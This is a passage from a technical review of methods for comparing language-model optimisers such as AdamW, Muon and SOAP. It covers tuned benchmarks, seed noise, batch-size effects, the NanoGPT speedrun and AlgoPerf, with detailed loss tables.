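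Lourie and colleagues choose how many models to train at each size by combining the weights of the extrapolation, the rule M^(−2/γ) and the compute each run needs, then solving for the number of runs that gives the smallest error at the target. In their example of four sizes, where each size needs four times as much compute per run as the one before, the largest size gets about 20 per cent fewer runs than the second largest but uses more than three times the compute. The smallest size gets the most runs but uses very little of the compute. The second smallest gets a single run because its weight is zero and it hardly affects the prediction. They have not yet run an experiment designed this way.

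Even a well-designed fit is too inaccurate to rank optimisers by itself. Choshen and colleagues found that different random starting weights can change the loss by up to 4 per cent, and they take 4 per cent as the best accuracy a law can usually reach. At a loss of 2.5 that is 0.1, about three times the gain that Wen and colleagues got from tuning. The laws of Lourie and colleagues were much more accurate at 268 million parameters, with a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character, or a little over 0.01 per token. They needed hundreds of runs per size to achieve this, and their target was only eight times larger than the largest fitted model. This error is still several times the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues counted as an improvement.

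## Tuned comparisons of optimisers at small sizes

Because fitted scaling laws are too imprecise to rank optimisers, researchers compare optimisers directly. They fix the model, the text and the number of tokens, tune each optimiser separately, and compare the validation losses at the end of training. These losses usually differ by a few hundredths, which researchers convert into an equivalent reduction in tokens or compute. Careless tuning or conversion can double the apparent gain or hide it.

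### From a gap in loss to a speedup

Wen and colleagues measure every optimiser against AdamW's loss curve. For each model size they train AdamW on several token budgets D, keep the best loss at each budget, and fit the curve

L(D) = aD^(−b) + c

If another optimiser reaches some loss with D₁ tokens, the curve gives D₂, the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speedup is D₂/D₁.

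With 130 million parameters, AdamW's best losses were 3.529, 3.409, 3.322 and 3.262 at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. (The tuning example that ended at 3.263 is labelled as this model in the paper, but its losses match those of the model with 300 million parameters.) The curve L = 3.115 + 0.414/√d, where d is the multiple of the Chinchilla ratio, comes within about 0.001 of all four losses. Muon reached 3.464 at d = 1. AdamW's curve falls to that loss at d = 1.41, so Muon's speedup is about 1.4.

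Loss falls slowly as tokens increase, so a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the speedup. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW's losses follow 2.669 + 0.236/√d. At d = 8, AdamW reached 2.752 and Muon 2.748, which gives a speedup of 1.11. Raising Muon's loss by 0.003, the smallest improvement that Wen and colleagues accepted while tuning, would cut the speedup to 1.03, and lowering it by the same amount would increase the speedup to 1.20.

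A rougher conversion treats the loss as a power of compute, L ∝ C^(−0.05). Qiu and co-workers, who argue that Muon's gain persists in larger models, use an exponent near this value. Dividing a 2 per cent change in loss by 0.05 gives a 40 per cent change in compute, or about 50 per cent more compute with compounding if the loss is to fall by 2 per cent. The exponent can be smaller if the model stays the same size and only the tokens increase. On the two AdamW curves above, it is about 0.06 for the small model at d = 1 and 0.015 for the large model at d = 8. Before compounding, the same percentage gap in loss therefore corresponds to about four times as large a percentage change in tokens for the large model.

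### AdamW, Muon and SOAP with repeated seeds

Few studies train the same configuration often enough to measure seed noise, the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, while testing FOAM, their version of SOAP. FOAM halves SOAP's memory use by keeping only one of SOAP's two matrices for each weight matrix and replacing a full-size running average with averages over rows and columns.

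The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on FineWeb at the Chinchilla ratio, with about half a million tokens per step. At 124 million parameters, they tuned each optimiser over a grid of five learning rates and five weight decays, and moved the grid whenever the best setting lay on its edge. At 350 and 760 million, they scaled the learning rate down as the model's width increased, tried five values around the result, and refined the best with a smaller grid. They then repeated the chosen settings with several seeds. The last two columns of the table use the exponent of 0.05 to convert the average losses into how many times as much compute AdamW would need to match them.

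| Parameters | Seeds | AdamW | Muon | SOAP | AdamW's compute to match Muon | AdamW's compute to match SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 11 | 3.370 ± 0.009 | 3.313 ± 0.008 | 3.305 ± 0.009 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| 350 million | 11 | 3.040 ± 0.012 | 2.998 ± 0.010 | 2.983 ± 0.012 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| 760 million | 3 | 2.847 ± 0.004 | 2.806 ± 0.005 | 2.791 ± 0.005 | 1.34 | 1.49 |
| 1.56 billion | 3 | 2.6365 ± 0.0002 | 2.6081 ± 0.0005 | 2.5951 ± 0.0007 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

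AdamW's losses support the exponent, giving 0.049 between the first two sizes and 0.042 between the second and third. Using 0.042 at 760 million parameters would raise Muon's figure from 1.34 to 1.41, so the second decimal place means little.

At 124 million parameters, one standard deviation of seed noise is 0.27 per cent of the loss, equivalent to about 5 per cent of compute. Muon's lead over AdamW is more than six times that noise. SOAP's loss is only 0.008 lower than Muon's, a difference of about one standard deviation. If the noise is normal and independent between runs, Muon would beat SOAP in about a quarter of single-run comparisons. At 1.56 billion parameters, the researchers evaluated every run on the same 20 million tokens and the noise fell below 0.001, so SOAP's lead of 0.013 over Muon is clear.

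An optimiser that needs fewer tokens does not always train faster. At 760 million parameters, SOAP took 2.3 times as long per step as AdamW. It reached AdamW's final loss in 22.7 hours, compared with 10.6 for AdamW, 11.1 for Muon and 10.5 for FOAM.

The recipe may also have favoured the newer optimisers. Yu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay but fixed the warmup at 2 per cent of the run (95 steps for the smallest model) and set both of AdamW's averaging constants to 0.95. For a model of nearly the same size, Wen and colleagues found that AdamW did best with a 2,000-step warmup and, at its best learning rate, failed to train with a 500-step warmup. Changing either averaging constant to 0.95 raised AdamW's loss by 0.006 to 0.010. Their best Muon runs at 1.2 billion parameters used no warmup. A short warmup probably hurts AdamW more than Muon, although a lower learning rate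 can partly compensate.

### Eleven optimisers at four sizes

Wen and colleagues tuned more settings and more optimisers. They compared eleven: AdamW; three variants that reduce the noise in its updates (NAdamW, MARS and Cautious AdamW); Lion and Adam-mini, which use less memory than AdamW; four matrix-preconditioned optimisers (Muon, SOAP, Scion and Kron); and Sophia, which estimates the curvature of the loss. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters.

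The researchers tuned the optimisers by coordinate descent. Starting from the hyperparameter values in each optimiser's original paper, they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid, kept any value that passed the 0.003 threshold, and repeated this until no change helped. They tuned every hyperparameter this way in six settings: the three smaller models at the Chinchilla ratio, and the smallest model at 2, 4 and 8 times that ratio.

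Full tuning in every setting would have taken too much compute, so the researchers looked for hyperparameters they could fix at one value across all six settings while keeping the loss within 0.0064 of the best. In six further settings they tuned only the remaining hyperparameters, which included learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, but only the learning rate for Muon. They then fitted a formula for each of these hyperparameters as a function of model size and tokens, and used it to choose settings for 1.2 billion parameters. In a full AdamW sweep at that size and the Chinchilla ratio, no configuration beat the formula's prediction by more than 0.003.

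The table gives some of the final losses, with Muon's speedup from AdamW curves of the form c + a/√d.

| Parameters | Multiple of the Chinchilla ratio | AdamW | Muon | SOAP | Muon's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1 | 3.529 | 3.464 | 3.487 | 1.4 |
| 130 million | 8 | 3.262 | 3.240 | 3.240 | 1.4 |
| 520 million | 1 | 3.110 | 3.073 | 3.079 | 1.3 |
| 520 million | 8 | 2.913 | 2.900 | 2.899 | 1.3 |
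| 1.2 billion | 1 | 2.905 | 2.886 | 2.940 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 billion | 8 | 2.752 | 2.748 | 2.749 | 1.1 |

Wen and colleagues found that no optimiser's speedup over AdamW exceeded about 1.4, although the developers of several had claimed 2. Up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-preconditioned optimisers averaged about 1.3, and those that treat each weight separately stayed below 1.2. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedups of Muon, SOAP and NAdamW were all about 1.1. NAdamW differs from AdamW only in giving the newest gradient extra weight in the momentum, yet it matched SOAP's loss of 2.749. The lower losses brought no visible gain in accuracy, which averaged 67.15 per cent over ten benchmarks for AdamW, 66.98 for Muon and 66.70 for NAdamW. Scaling laws fitted in the same study predict that Muon will do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

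The measurements at 1.2 billion parameters are less reliable than those at smaller sizes. At the Chinchilla ratio, the researchers used 20 runs to tune AdamW, but tried only two learning rates for Muon and ran SOAP once. To save memory, they also split SOAP's matrices into blocks and stored its momentum at low precision, and they note that both changes may have hurt its performance. SOAP finished behind AdamW. Yu and colleagues, who tried 11 to 14 settings for each optimiser at 1.56 billion parameters, found SOAP well ahead of AdamW. Part of the fall to 1.1 may therefore reflect less thorough tuning of the newer optimisers.

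Wen and colleagues also report that SOAP and Kron overtake Muon when training uses 8 or more times the Chinchilla ratio. They suggest that the running averages of squared gradients in SOAP and Kron, which Muon lacks, help more in long runs. Their losses show that Muon's lead over SOAP disappears, but don't establish that SOAP overtakes it. At the Chinchilla ratio, Muon's loss was 0.023 lower than SOAP's with 130 million parameters. At 8 times the ratio, the two were within 0.002 of each other at all four sizes, and at 16 times, SOAP led by 0.001 at both sizes tested. These differences are smaller than the 0.003 threshold for accepting a change in tuning, and much smaller than the seed noise of 0.009 that Yu and colleagues measured at a similar size.

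### Under-tuned baselines

Many of the claimed twofold speedups came from comparing new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers took their AdamW settings from GPT-3's recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues showed that raising only the learning rate makes AdamW up to twice as fast in a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser that matched a well-tuned AdamW would therefore have appeared up to twice as fast. SOAP's developers, who tuned their baseline separately, had claimed a 1.4-fold speedup, and Wen and colleagues measured 1.2 to 1.3 at 300 and 520 million parameters.

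Giving every optimiser the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair either. Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and Kron with about 0.5, while 0.1 usually worked best for AdamW. Kron beat AdamW only with the larger value. The best settings can also be next to ones that fail. At 520 million parameters, AdamW reached a loss of 3.110 with a learning rate of 0.004 but ended at 7.837 with 0.008. The grid had no value between these two, so a better learning rate may have gone untested.

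Data handling can weaken a baseline too. Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate and still measured a twofold speedup for Sophia. Three of them, Hall, Ma and Liang, later worked on the new benchmark, where AdamW's poor performance was traced largely to the program that loaded the training text. The program had not fully shuffled the text, so each machine processed related passages together. This made AdamW unstable at high learning rates, and the best rate found with that program was far too low for properly shuffled text. The older dataset may also have contributed. With full shuffling, Sophia gave no significant speedup below 500 million parameters.

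*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measures how much of the reported gain from Muon-SW, a version of Muon that changes weight decay during the run, comes from tuning. At learning rate η, ordinary weight decay λ multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. Muon-SW multiplies them by 1 − η²λ/η_max, where η_max is the peak learning rate, so its decay weakens faster as the learning rate falls. Over a whole run with Xin's main schedule, Muon-SW applies about 73 per cent as much decay as the ordinary method.

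Xin trained small mixture-of-experts models on a single older graphics processor, with 1.9, 3.9 and 15 million active parameters (those that each token passes through). At a shared setting, Muon-SW led by 0.035 bits per byte in the smallest model, a compute saving of 1.52 times. But the shared setting applied far too much decay, as the best product of learning rate and weight decay was 0.19 of the shared value for ordinary Muon and 0.27 for Muon-SW. Muon-SW did better there largely because it applied less decay. After Xin tuned the learning rate and the product together for each method, the lead fell to 0.0026 and the saving to 1.03 times. Muon-SW still did better in all four pairs of seeds, but the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.0018, just short of the 0.002 threshold Xin had set in advance for a practically important gain.

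The remaining gain grew with size. The table uses a simpler sweep that Xin could run at all three sizes.

| Active parameters | Lead at the shared setting | Lead after tuning | Share that survives tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The share of the lead that survived tuning doubled, partly because the tuned lead grew by about 40 per cent and partly because the untuned lead shrank as the best settings moved closer to the shared one. The trend is suggestive at best, because each of the two larger sizes had only one seed per setting and some of the best settings lay beyond the edge of the sweep. Xin also predicted the best settings for the largest model from those of the two smaller ones. Using these predictions would have worsened the results by 0.0014 for ordinary decay and 0.0020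 for Muon-SW, a sizeable part of the lead being measured. An optimiser comparison at a new size therefore needs fresh tuning for both methods.

### Curves that mislead before the end of a run

Comparing optimisers partway through a run saves compute but may rank them wrongly. While the learning rate is high, the weights keep jumping around the low-loss region, which raises the loss. This extra loss shrinks as the learning rate falls, by an amount that depends on the optimiser and its settings. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross as the learning rate fell, sometimes several times. Early curves also tended to exaggerate the differences between optimisers, and changing only the weight decay could produce a fast start followed by a plateau.

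Wen and colleagues use this effect to explain part of the twofold speedup that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, reported for Muon. Moonshot compared the optimisers on mixture-of-experts models before the learning rate had fully decayed, which may have favoured Muon. In its scaling experiments, Moonshot also trained AdamW with learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009, well below the best values that Wen and colleagues found.

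Loss curves can also understate a gain. Going by the times that Yu and colleagues report, Muon reached AdamW's final loss after about 80 per cent of the steps at all three of their smaller sizes, which suggests a speedup of about 1.25. Converting the final losses into a speedup gave 1.3 to 1.4. Muon's learning rate was still falling when it reached AdamW's final loss. A Muon run planned for fewer steps would have finished its decay earlier and could have reached the same loss with fewer tokens. The safest comparison uses a separate run, with its own complete schedule, for each token budget.

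### Batch size and gradient noise

As the batch size B grows, the gradient becomes less noisy. While noise dominates, a batch twice as large allows larger steps, and the model needs about half as many of them. Once the batch is large enough to make the noise small, the curvature of the loss limits the step size, and further tokens per step help little. A common approximation for the number of steps S needed to reach a given loss is

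S = S_min(1 + B*/B)

S_min is the number of steps needed with a perfect gradient, and B* is the critical batch size, beyond which more tokens per step save few steps. A run of S steps with batch size B uses B × S = S_min(B + B*) tokens in total. Far below B*, the total hardly depends on the batch size. Far above B*, it grows in proportion to the batch size, and a run with a fixed number of tokens ends with a higher loss.

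Better optimisers can tolerate larger batches. Yu and colleagues trained their smallest model on the same 2.49 billion tokens at three batch sizes, retuning the learning rate for each.

| Tokens per step | Steps | AdamW | Muon | FOAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 4,750 | 3.370 | 3.313 | 3.309 |
| 1 million | 2,375 | 3.465 | 3.323 | 3.315 |
| 2 million | 1,188 | 3.956 | 3.384 | 3.364 |

Muon's lead over AdamW grew with batch size, from 0.057 to 0.142 and then 0.572, although the two larger batches had one seed each. By the rule with exponent 0.05, the lead is equivalent to a 1.4-fold compute saving at half a million tokens per step and a 2.3-fold saving at one million. A researcher who uses the same large batch for every optimiser can therefore get a large speedup without misreporting anything. Letting each optimiser use its own best batch size gives a fairer estimate of the saving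 in tokens, but a developer who needs large batches to spread a run over many processors may care more about the large-batch result.

Wen and colleagues tuned the batch size, but AdamW's best value for the 130-million-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio was 128 passages, or about half a million tokens, the smallest they tried. A smaller batch might have lowered AdamW's loss and Muon's speedup at that size. This does not explain the drop in speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, because Muon's speedup stayed near 1.4 when the 130-million-parameter model trained on eight times as many tokens. With that longer training, AdamW did equally well with 128 and 256 passages, so the lower limit on batch size was no longer raising its loss.

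Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, extended the comparison to a single passage per step. They trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, in batches of 1 to 4,096 passages of 512 tokens each. Training took fewer than 300 steps at the largest batch size and about 1.2 million at the smallest. For each batch size they jointly tuned the learning rate and any averaging constants for Adam, Muon, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adafactor, a version of Adam that uses less memory. SGD subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weights, without momentum or running averages.

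All four optimisers did best with one passage per step and reached similar losses there. As the batch grew, every optimiser got worse and the gaps between them widened. Marek and colleagues suggest that a long step depends on predicting the loss far from the current weights, which is harder. Short steps need less prediction and avoid the overshooting that momentum dampens. Earlier work had found SGD far worse than Adam on language models, but one of the main studies used no batch smaller than 64 passages.

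Adam needed one adjustment, a larger β₂, to work with tiny batches. After n steps, a gradient's contribution to Adam's average of squared gradients has shrunk by a factor of β₂ⁿ. With β₂ = 0.98, it halves in about 34 steps. That is 18 million tokens if each step uses half a million tokens, but only about 17,000 if each step uses one passage of 512, and an average over so little text is very noisy. Marek and colleagues therefore kept the half-life constant in tokens, and used β₂ = 0.9999 when they trained a model with 124 million parameters one passage at a time. They attribute earlier reports that Adam fails with small batches to β₂ being left unchanged.

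Training a small model with tiny batches can make all optimisers look alike, but large runs use large batches, where optimisers may differ. To predict a large run, a small experiment should use about the same ratio of batch size to critical batch size.

### Why two large benchmarks disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared eleven optimisers at about the same time as Wen and colleagues and obtained a different ranking. They trained about 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 processor-hours, using dense models with 124, 210, 583 and 720 million parameters and a mixture of experts with 520 million. They trained all the models on FineWeb in passages of 512 tokens. At 720 million parameters, with a million tokens per step and budgets of about 8, 16 and 48 billion tokens, AdEMAMix and MARS did best by a clear margin.

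AdEMAMix and MARS are both modified versions of AdamW. AdEMAMix adds a second running average of the gradient that decays very slowly, so gradients from much earlier in training still contribute. MARS adds to each new gradient a multiple of its change from the previous one, which helps the momentum track the gradient as it changes.

Wen and colleagues think batch size is the main cause of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning at 124 million parameters, with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never used batches below 400,000 tokens. Small batches give noisy gradients, so methods that average more gradients should benefit. This could explain AdEMAMix's lead, but it fits MARS poorly, because Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did badly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew.

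Tuning better explains the ranking at 720 million parameters. Semenov and colleagues carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models and did not retune them for some optimisers. Wen and colleagues found that the best rates at 520 million parameters were usually 0.004 to 0.008. They also improved Muon's results by giving it a separate learning rate for the embeddings. With these settings, Muon beat MARS by 0.028 at the Chinchilla ratio and by 0.006 at eight times that ratio. They did not test AdEMAMix, so how it compares with a well-tuned Muon is unknown.

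To save compute, Semenov and colleagues tuned each optimiser on a short run and reused the settings for longer ones, but the best settings changed with run length. A weight decay of 0.5 worked best in short runs and 0.1 in long ones, and AdamW needed a slower average of squared gradients in long runs. When they tuned again for 16.8 billion tokens at 124 million parameters, SOAP and Muon came closer to AdEMAMix. The ranking stayed the same when they reused the new settings for twice as many tokens.

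Semenov and colleagues also show how much a ranking depends on the training recipe that the optimisers share. SOAP's developers had used a setting in which the learning rate fell only to 10 per cent of its peak, weight decay was tiny, and the loss included an extra penalty on the output layer. Semenov and colleagues lowered the final learning rate to 1 per cent of the peak, raised weight decay to 0.1 and dropped the penalty. AdamW then beat SOAP at 583 million parameters with two million tokens per step. Yu and colleagues also stopped the learning-rate decay at 10 per cent, so their recipe may have exaggerated SOAP's lead over AdamW. Muon was sensitive to weight decay. Its original version applies none to the matrices inside the network, and Semenov and colleagues found it much worse than a version that does, which did consistently well in all their tests.

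### Where tuned comparisons stop

A tuned comparison measures the gain of one optimiser over another for a particular model size, batch size, token budget and training recipe. The largest models in the studies above have 720 million, 1.2 billion and 1.56 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. Wen and colleagues used 32 layers at all four sizes and changed only the width, so their trend leaves out any effect of greater depth. Wen and colleagues, Semenov and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues each used a single mixture of training data.

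The cost of tuning limits how large the models in these comparisons can be. AdamW's full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters took 20 runs. At 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio, 20 runs would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations and cost roughly $140,000 to $660,000 at the prices that Epoch AI assumes. Repeating the sweep for eleven optimisers at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio would cost 165 times as much, about $24 million to $110 million. Researchers who want to compare optimisers in larger models therefore have to set most hyperparameters by rule and tune only a few.

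## Speed competitions on small models

In each of the tuned comparisons so far, one team had to tune every optimiser equally well. In a public competition, entrants who want to win do the tuning. The organiser fixes a target, and whoever reaches it fastest holds the record until someone beats it. Muon came out of one such competition, the NanoGPT speedrun.

### The rules of the NanoGPT speedrun

In May 2024, a program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy could reproduce the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) in 45 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. The programmer Keller Jordan made that time the first entry in a list of records. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) set the task of reaching Karpathy's validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb as fast as possible on the same hardware. Entrants publish their code, and they may change the architecture, optimiser,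 batch size and numerical precision. They may not change the streams of training and validation tokens, or use compiler options that save a few seconds of training but add half an hour of preparation.

An entrant's program must assign a probability of at least e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760) to the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text. Any valid probability model of the text is allowed, so entrants can evaluate on passages of any length.

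Loss varies with the random seed, so a single run could reach the target by chance. Entrants therefore submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the mean loss is 3.28 or lower. For n runs with standard deviation s, the average must be below the target by at least t·s/√n, where t is about 2.8 for ten runs. Ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.002 would need to average about 3.278 or lower.

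Jordan waived the test of mean loss for entries that only make the same computation run faster, since they should not affect the loss. In 2025 one record holder ran the test anyway and found that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had a mean loss of 3.281, just above the 3.28 target. Jordan said he had probably caused this by changing the constants for converting the output layer to 8-bit numbers while re-timing an earlier record, and he let the four records stand. By the rough rule that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, an excess of 0.001 corresponds to about 0.6 per cent of the run, more than the roughly 0.4 per cent that records 23 and 24 each cut from the time.

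### From 45 minutes to 7 seconds

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Tuned learning rate, new encoding of token positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Four changes to the network and its starting weights |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | FlexAttention |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Several changes to attention and to Muon's code |
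| October 2025 | 2.3 minutes | NorMuon, a refinement of Muon |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | Large n-gram table, fewer layers, low-precision arithmetic |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | N-gram hints |

Until late 2025, most of the speedup came from learning more per token. Karpathy's program needed 10 billion tokens, and the record in October 2025 needed 0.73 billion, about 14 times fewer. Training time fell by a factor of 19 over the same period, so faster processing of each token contributed only a factor of about 1.4. The October record trained its 124-million-parameter model on about six tokens per parameter, less than a third of the Chinchilla ratio.

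The FlexAttention record shows how much an entrant can gain from new software. Earlier programs cut the text into passages of 1,024 tokens, and each position attended to everything before it in its passage. The record-setting program ran sequences of about 64,000 tokens and used FlexAttention, then a new PyTorch feature, to limit which positions attend to which. The record time fell by 30 per cent.

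Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than Karpathy's program. Brunborg uses the machine's otherwise idle CPUs to build a table of the tokens that follow each n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On validation passages that occur only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 for the record model. Most of the improvement, however, comes from ordinary short phrases.

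The hints come from about 50 times as much text as the October 2025 record trained on. Looking text up is a reasonable way to predict it, but the record is almost no evidence of how fast a network learns. The rules fix the token streams but do not mention tables built from text outside the model's training run. A smaller improvement in 2026 cut the record time by 0.4 per cent by ruling out impossible continuations during validation only, which raised the score without changing what the model had learned. The rules have also excluded a real saving. In January 2025 one entrant used a better tokeniser that nearly halved the vocabulary while covering as many bytes per token. The run took 2.77 minutes, when the record was about 3, but it did not count because it changed the tokens.

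METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026, when the total speedup was 31-fold. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun for 1.6. One person made the classification with help from an AI coding tool, so the boundaries between categories are approximate, but most of the progress clearly came from combining known methods. Inventions have become more common over time. Muon was the only one among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records introduced something new. The list omits failed attempts, so the effort behind each gain is unknown.

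### Muon's origin and Jordan's case for speedruns

Jordan worked out most of Muon's details in a sister competition on CIFAR-10, where trials led him to orthogonalise after applying momentum, use a polynomial of degree five, and choose constants that trade accuracy for speed. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested the Newton–Schulz iteration in 2024 as a way to compute Shampoo's matrices, and Bernstein sent the group a draft. In October 2024 Muon cut the NanoGPT record by 21 per cent. Jordan and colleagues reported that it reduced the tokens needed by a factor of about 1.5 and added under 2 per cent to running time. Wen and colleagues later measured a factor of about 1.4 at almost the same model size.

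Jordan never wrote a formal paper on Muon. Srivastava (2025), in *Muon in Modded NanoGPT*, quotes his explanation that he saw no connection between publishing good results for an optimiser and the optimiser working. Jordan added, "I only trust speedruns." In a paper, the same people tune the new optimiser and the baseline, and they benefit if the baseline does badly, as it did in many of the papers that claimed twofold speedups over AdamW. In a speedrun, the baseline is the standing record, which many people have already tried to improve. Anyone who suspects that an older method with better settings would do as well can run it and, if right, take the record. The score is a time, so slow optimiser steps count against it. Checking a result is also cheap. A run of 2 minutes 20 seconds, plus about seven minutes of compilation, costs two to four dollars at the processor prices that Epoch AI assumes.

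The argument works best for comparisons with the current record holder. Once Muon held the record, competitors had no reason to keep tuning AdamW, and they kept the architectural changes that worked well with Muon. A rival optimiser now has to beat Muon on a network that entrants have spent two years fitting to Muon. *modded nanogpt remixed* reorders the changes in the record history to measure how much a tuned Muon improves on AdamW in a standard transformer.

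Later refinements of Muon brought much smaller gains. Polar Express, which uses a different polynomial for each pass of the orthogonalisation, cut the record time by 0.3 per cent. NorMuon, which also divides the parts of each update by a running average of their size, cut it by 0.6 per cent. Raising the batch size during training, which Srivastava links to Muon's tolerance of large batches, cut it by 2 per cent.

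Critics also object that speedrun methods won't work at scale. Jordan answers that nobody can fully refute this, since there is always a larger model, but concedes that some tricks probably won't transfer, especially a cap on the size of the model's output scores. As counter-evidence, Jordan scaled the October 2024 program to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program.

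A second track gives a cleaner comparison. Its target is a loss of 2.92, which Karpathy's program reached in 5.8 hours with 350 million parameters. In January 2025 the small-model record was 15 times faster than Karpathy's program. Two days later Jordan entered a scaled-up version of the record program on the second track and finished in 29.3 minutes, about 12 times faster than the 5.8-hour baseline. Most of the speedup therefore carried over to a model nearly three times as large. Some settings did not. Entrants soon added ordinary weight decay to the larger model and later removed the 8-bit output layer, which had helped the small one. Srivastava found that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good in the small speedrun, where training ends before large weights cause problems.

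### The optimiser track

A newer track, which Jordan also set up, fixes the data and the model architecture. Entrants may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the starting weights and settings such as learning rate and weight decay, and the score is the number of steps to a target loss. They must again show that the result is not due to a lucky seed. These rules separate the optimiser's effect from the network's, but they don't penalise optimisers with slow steps, such as SOAP.

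Muon was the reference optimiser, and its results improved as people tuned it. A *Leaderboard* for the track lists two Muon baselines from April 2026. With a learning rate of 0.02 and weight decay of 0.01, Muon needed 3,600 steps. Raising both settings by a quarter reduced this to 3,500. A rival that needed 3,500 steps would have beaten the first baseline but only tied with the second. Another early result used settings from NorMuon's records, including a learning rate of 0.035, so part of NorMuon's apparent advantage may have been a better learning rate.

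The number of steps to beat kept falling. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect's account of agents competing on the track, one agent's first set of modifications reached the target in 3,296 steps, 204 fewer than the better April baseline. Prime Intellect's later comparison of agents, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, starts from a baseline of 3,290 steps, six fewer than that entry needed.

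In the first round, the agents tried SOAP and Shampoo, sometimes without retuning the learning rate, and dropped them. By the third round, both agents' best entries used SOAP for some of the network's matrices.

The scoring rule also affects the learning rate schedule. The best agent entry was scheduled to run for about 3,050 steps but reached the target more than 100 steps before the end, while the learning rate was still falling. A tuned comparison measures the loss at the end of a schedule, so it could rank the same optimiser differently.

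### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf makes the opposite choice to the speedrun on almost every point of design. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues reported its newest results in September 2026 in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. The benchmark covers nine tasks, including speech recognition, translation, image classification, medical scan reconstruction and a decoder-only language model, which was added in the latest version. Each task has a fixed model, a target and a time limit on four A100 GPUs. The language model must reach a perplexity (e raised to the loss) of 22.3, or a loss of about 3.10, on educational web text within roughly nine hours, or 1.5 times as long on the self-tuning track.

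Entrants submit only a training algorithm, written as five functions that do not change the model or the data. The rules also limit tuning. On the external-tuning track, an entrant submits one hyperparameter search space for all tasks, the organisers draw several configurations from it, and the best result on each task counts. On the self-tuning track, the entrant must use the same configuration for all nine tasks, except for the batch size. Any tuning the algorithm does itself counts towards its time.

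To score well, an algorithm must be consistently fast across tasks. For each factor τ of 1 or more, the organisers calculate the fraction of tasks on which the algorithm reached the target within τ times the fastest entry's time. The score is the normalised area under the curve of this fraction plotted against τ, and an algorithm that came first on every task would score 1.

Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights over the run instead of lowering the learning rate, came first among 13 self-tuning entries, as it had in the original competition. It reached the target on six of the nine tasks. The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix, the optimiser that did best in the benchmark of Semenov and colleagues. Its developers had set the slow running average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last 8,000 to 113,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry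 that did use the slow average came twelfth, although it reached the language-model target in 27 per cent of the time limit, compared with 38 per cent for the baseline.

Muon came sixth, but it rose to first when the researchers made every target 12 per cent easier, because it had often narrowly missed the original targets. Its hyperparameters affected its score more than the efficiency of its code did. With the same program, one set of hyperparameters gave a score of 0.31 and another gave 0.42, while spreading the matrix calculations over the processors raised the score from 0.38 to 0.42.

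Kasimbeg and colleagues measured this dependence on tuning by running 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on all nine tasks. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time the run took to reach the target, so a run that needed half the limit scored 2. For runs that did not reach the target, they estimated the time. DiLoCo, in the last row, takes several AdamW steps and then one larger step, with momentum, in their combined direction.

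| Optimiser | Hyperparameters tuned | Best setting for each task | Best single setting for all | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 5 | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NAdamW | 3 | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
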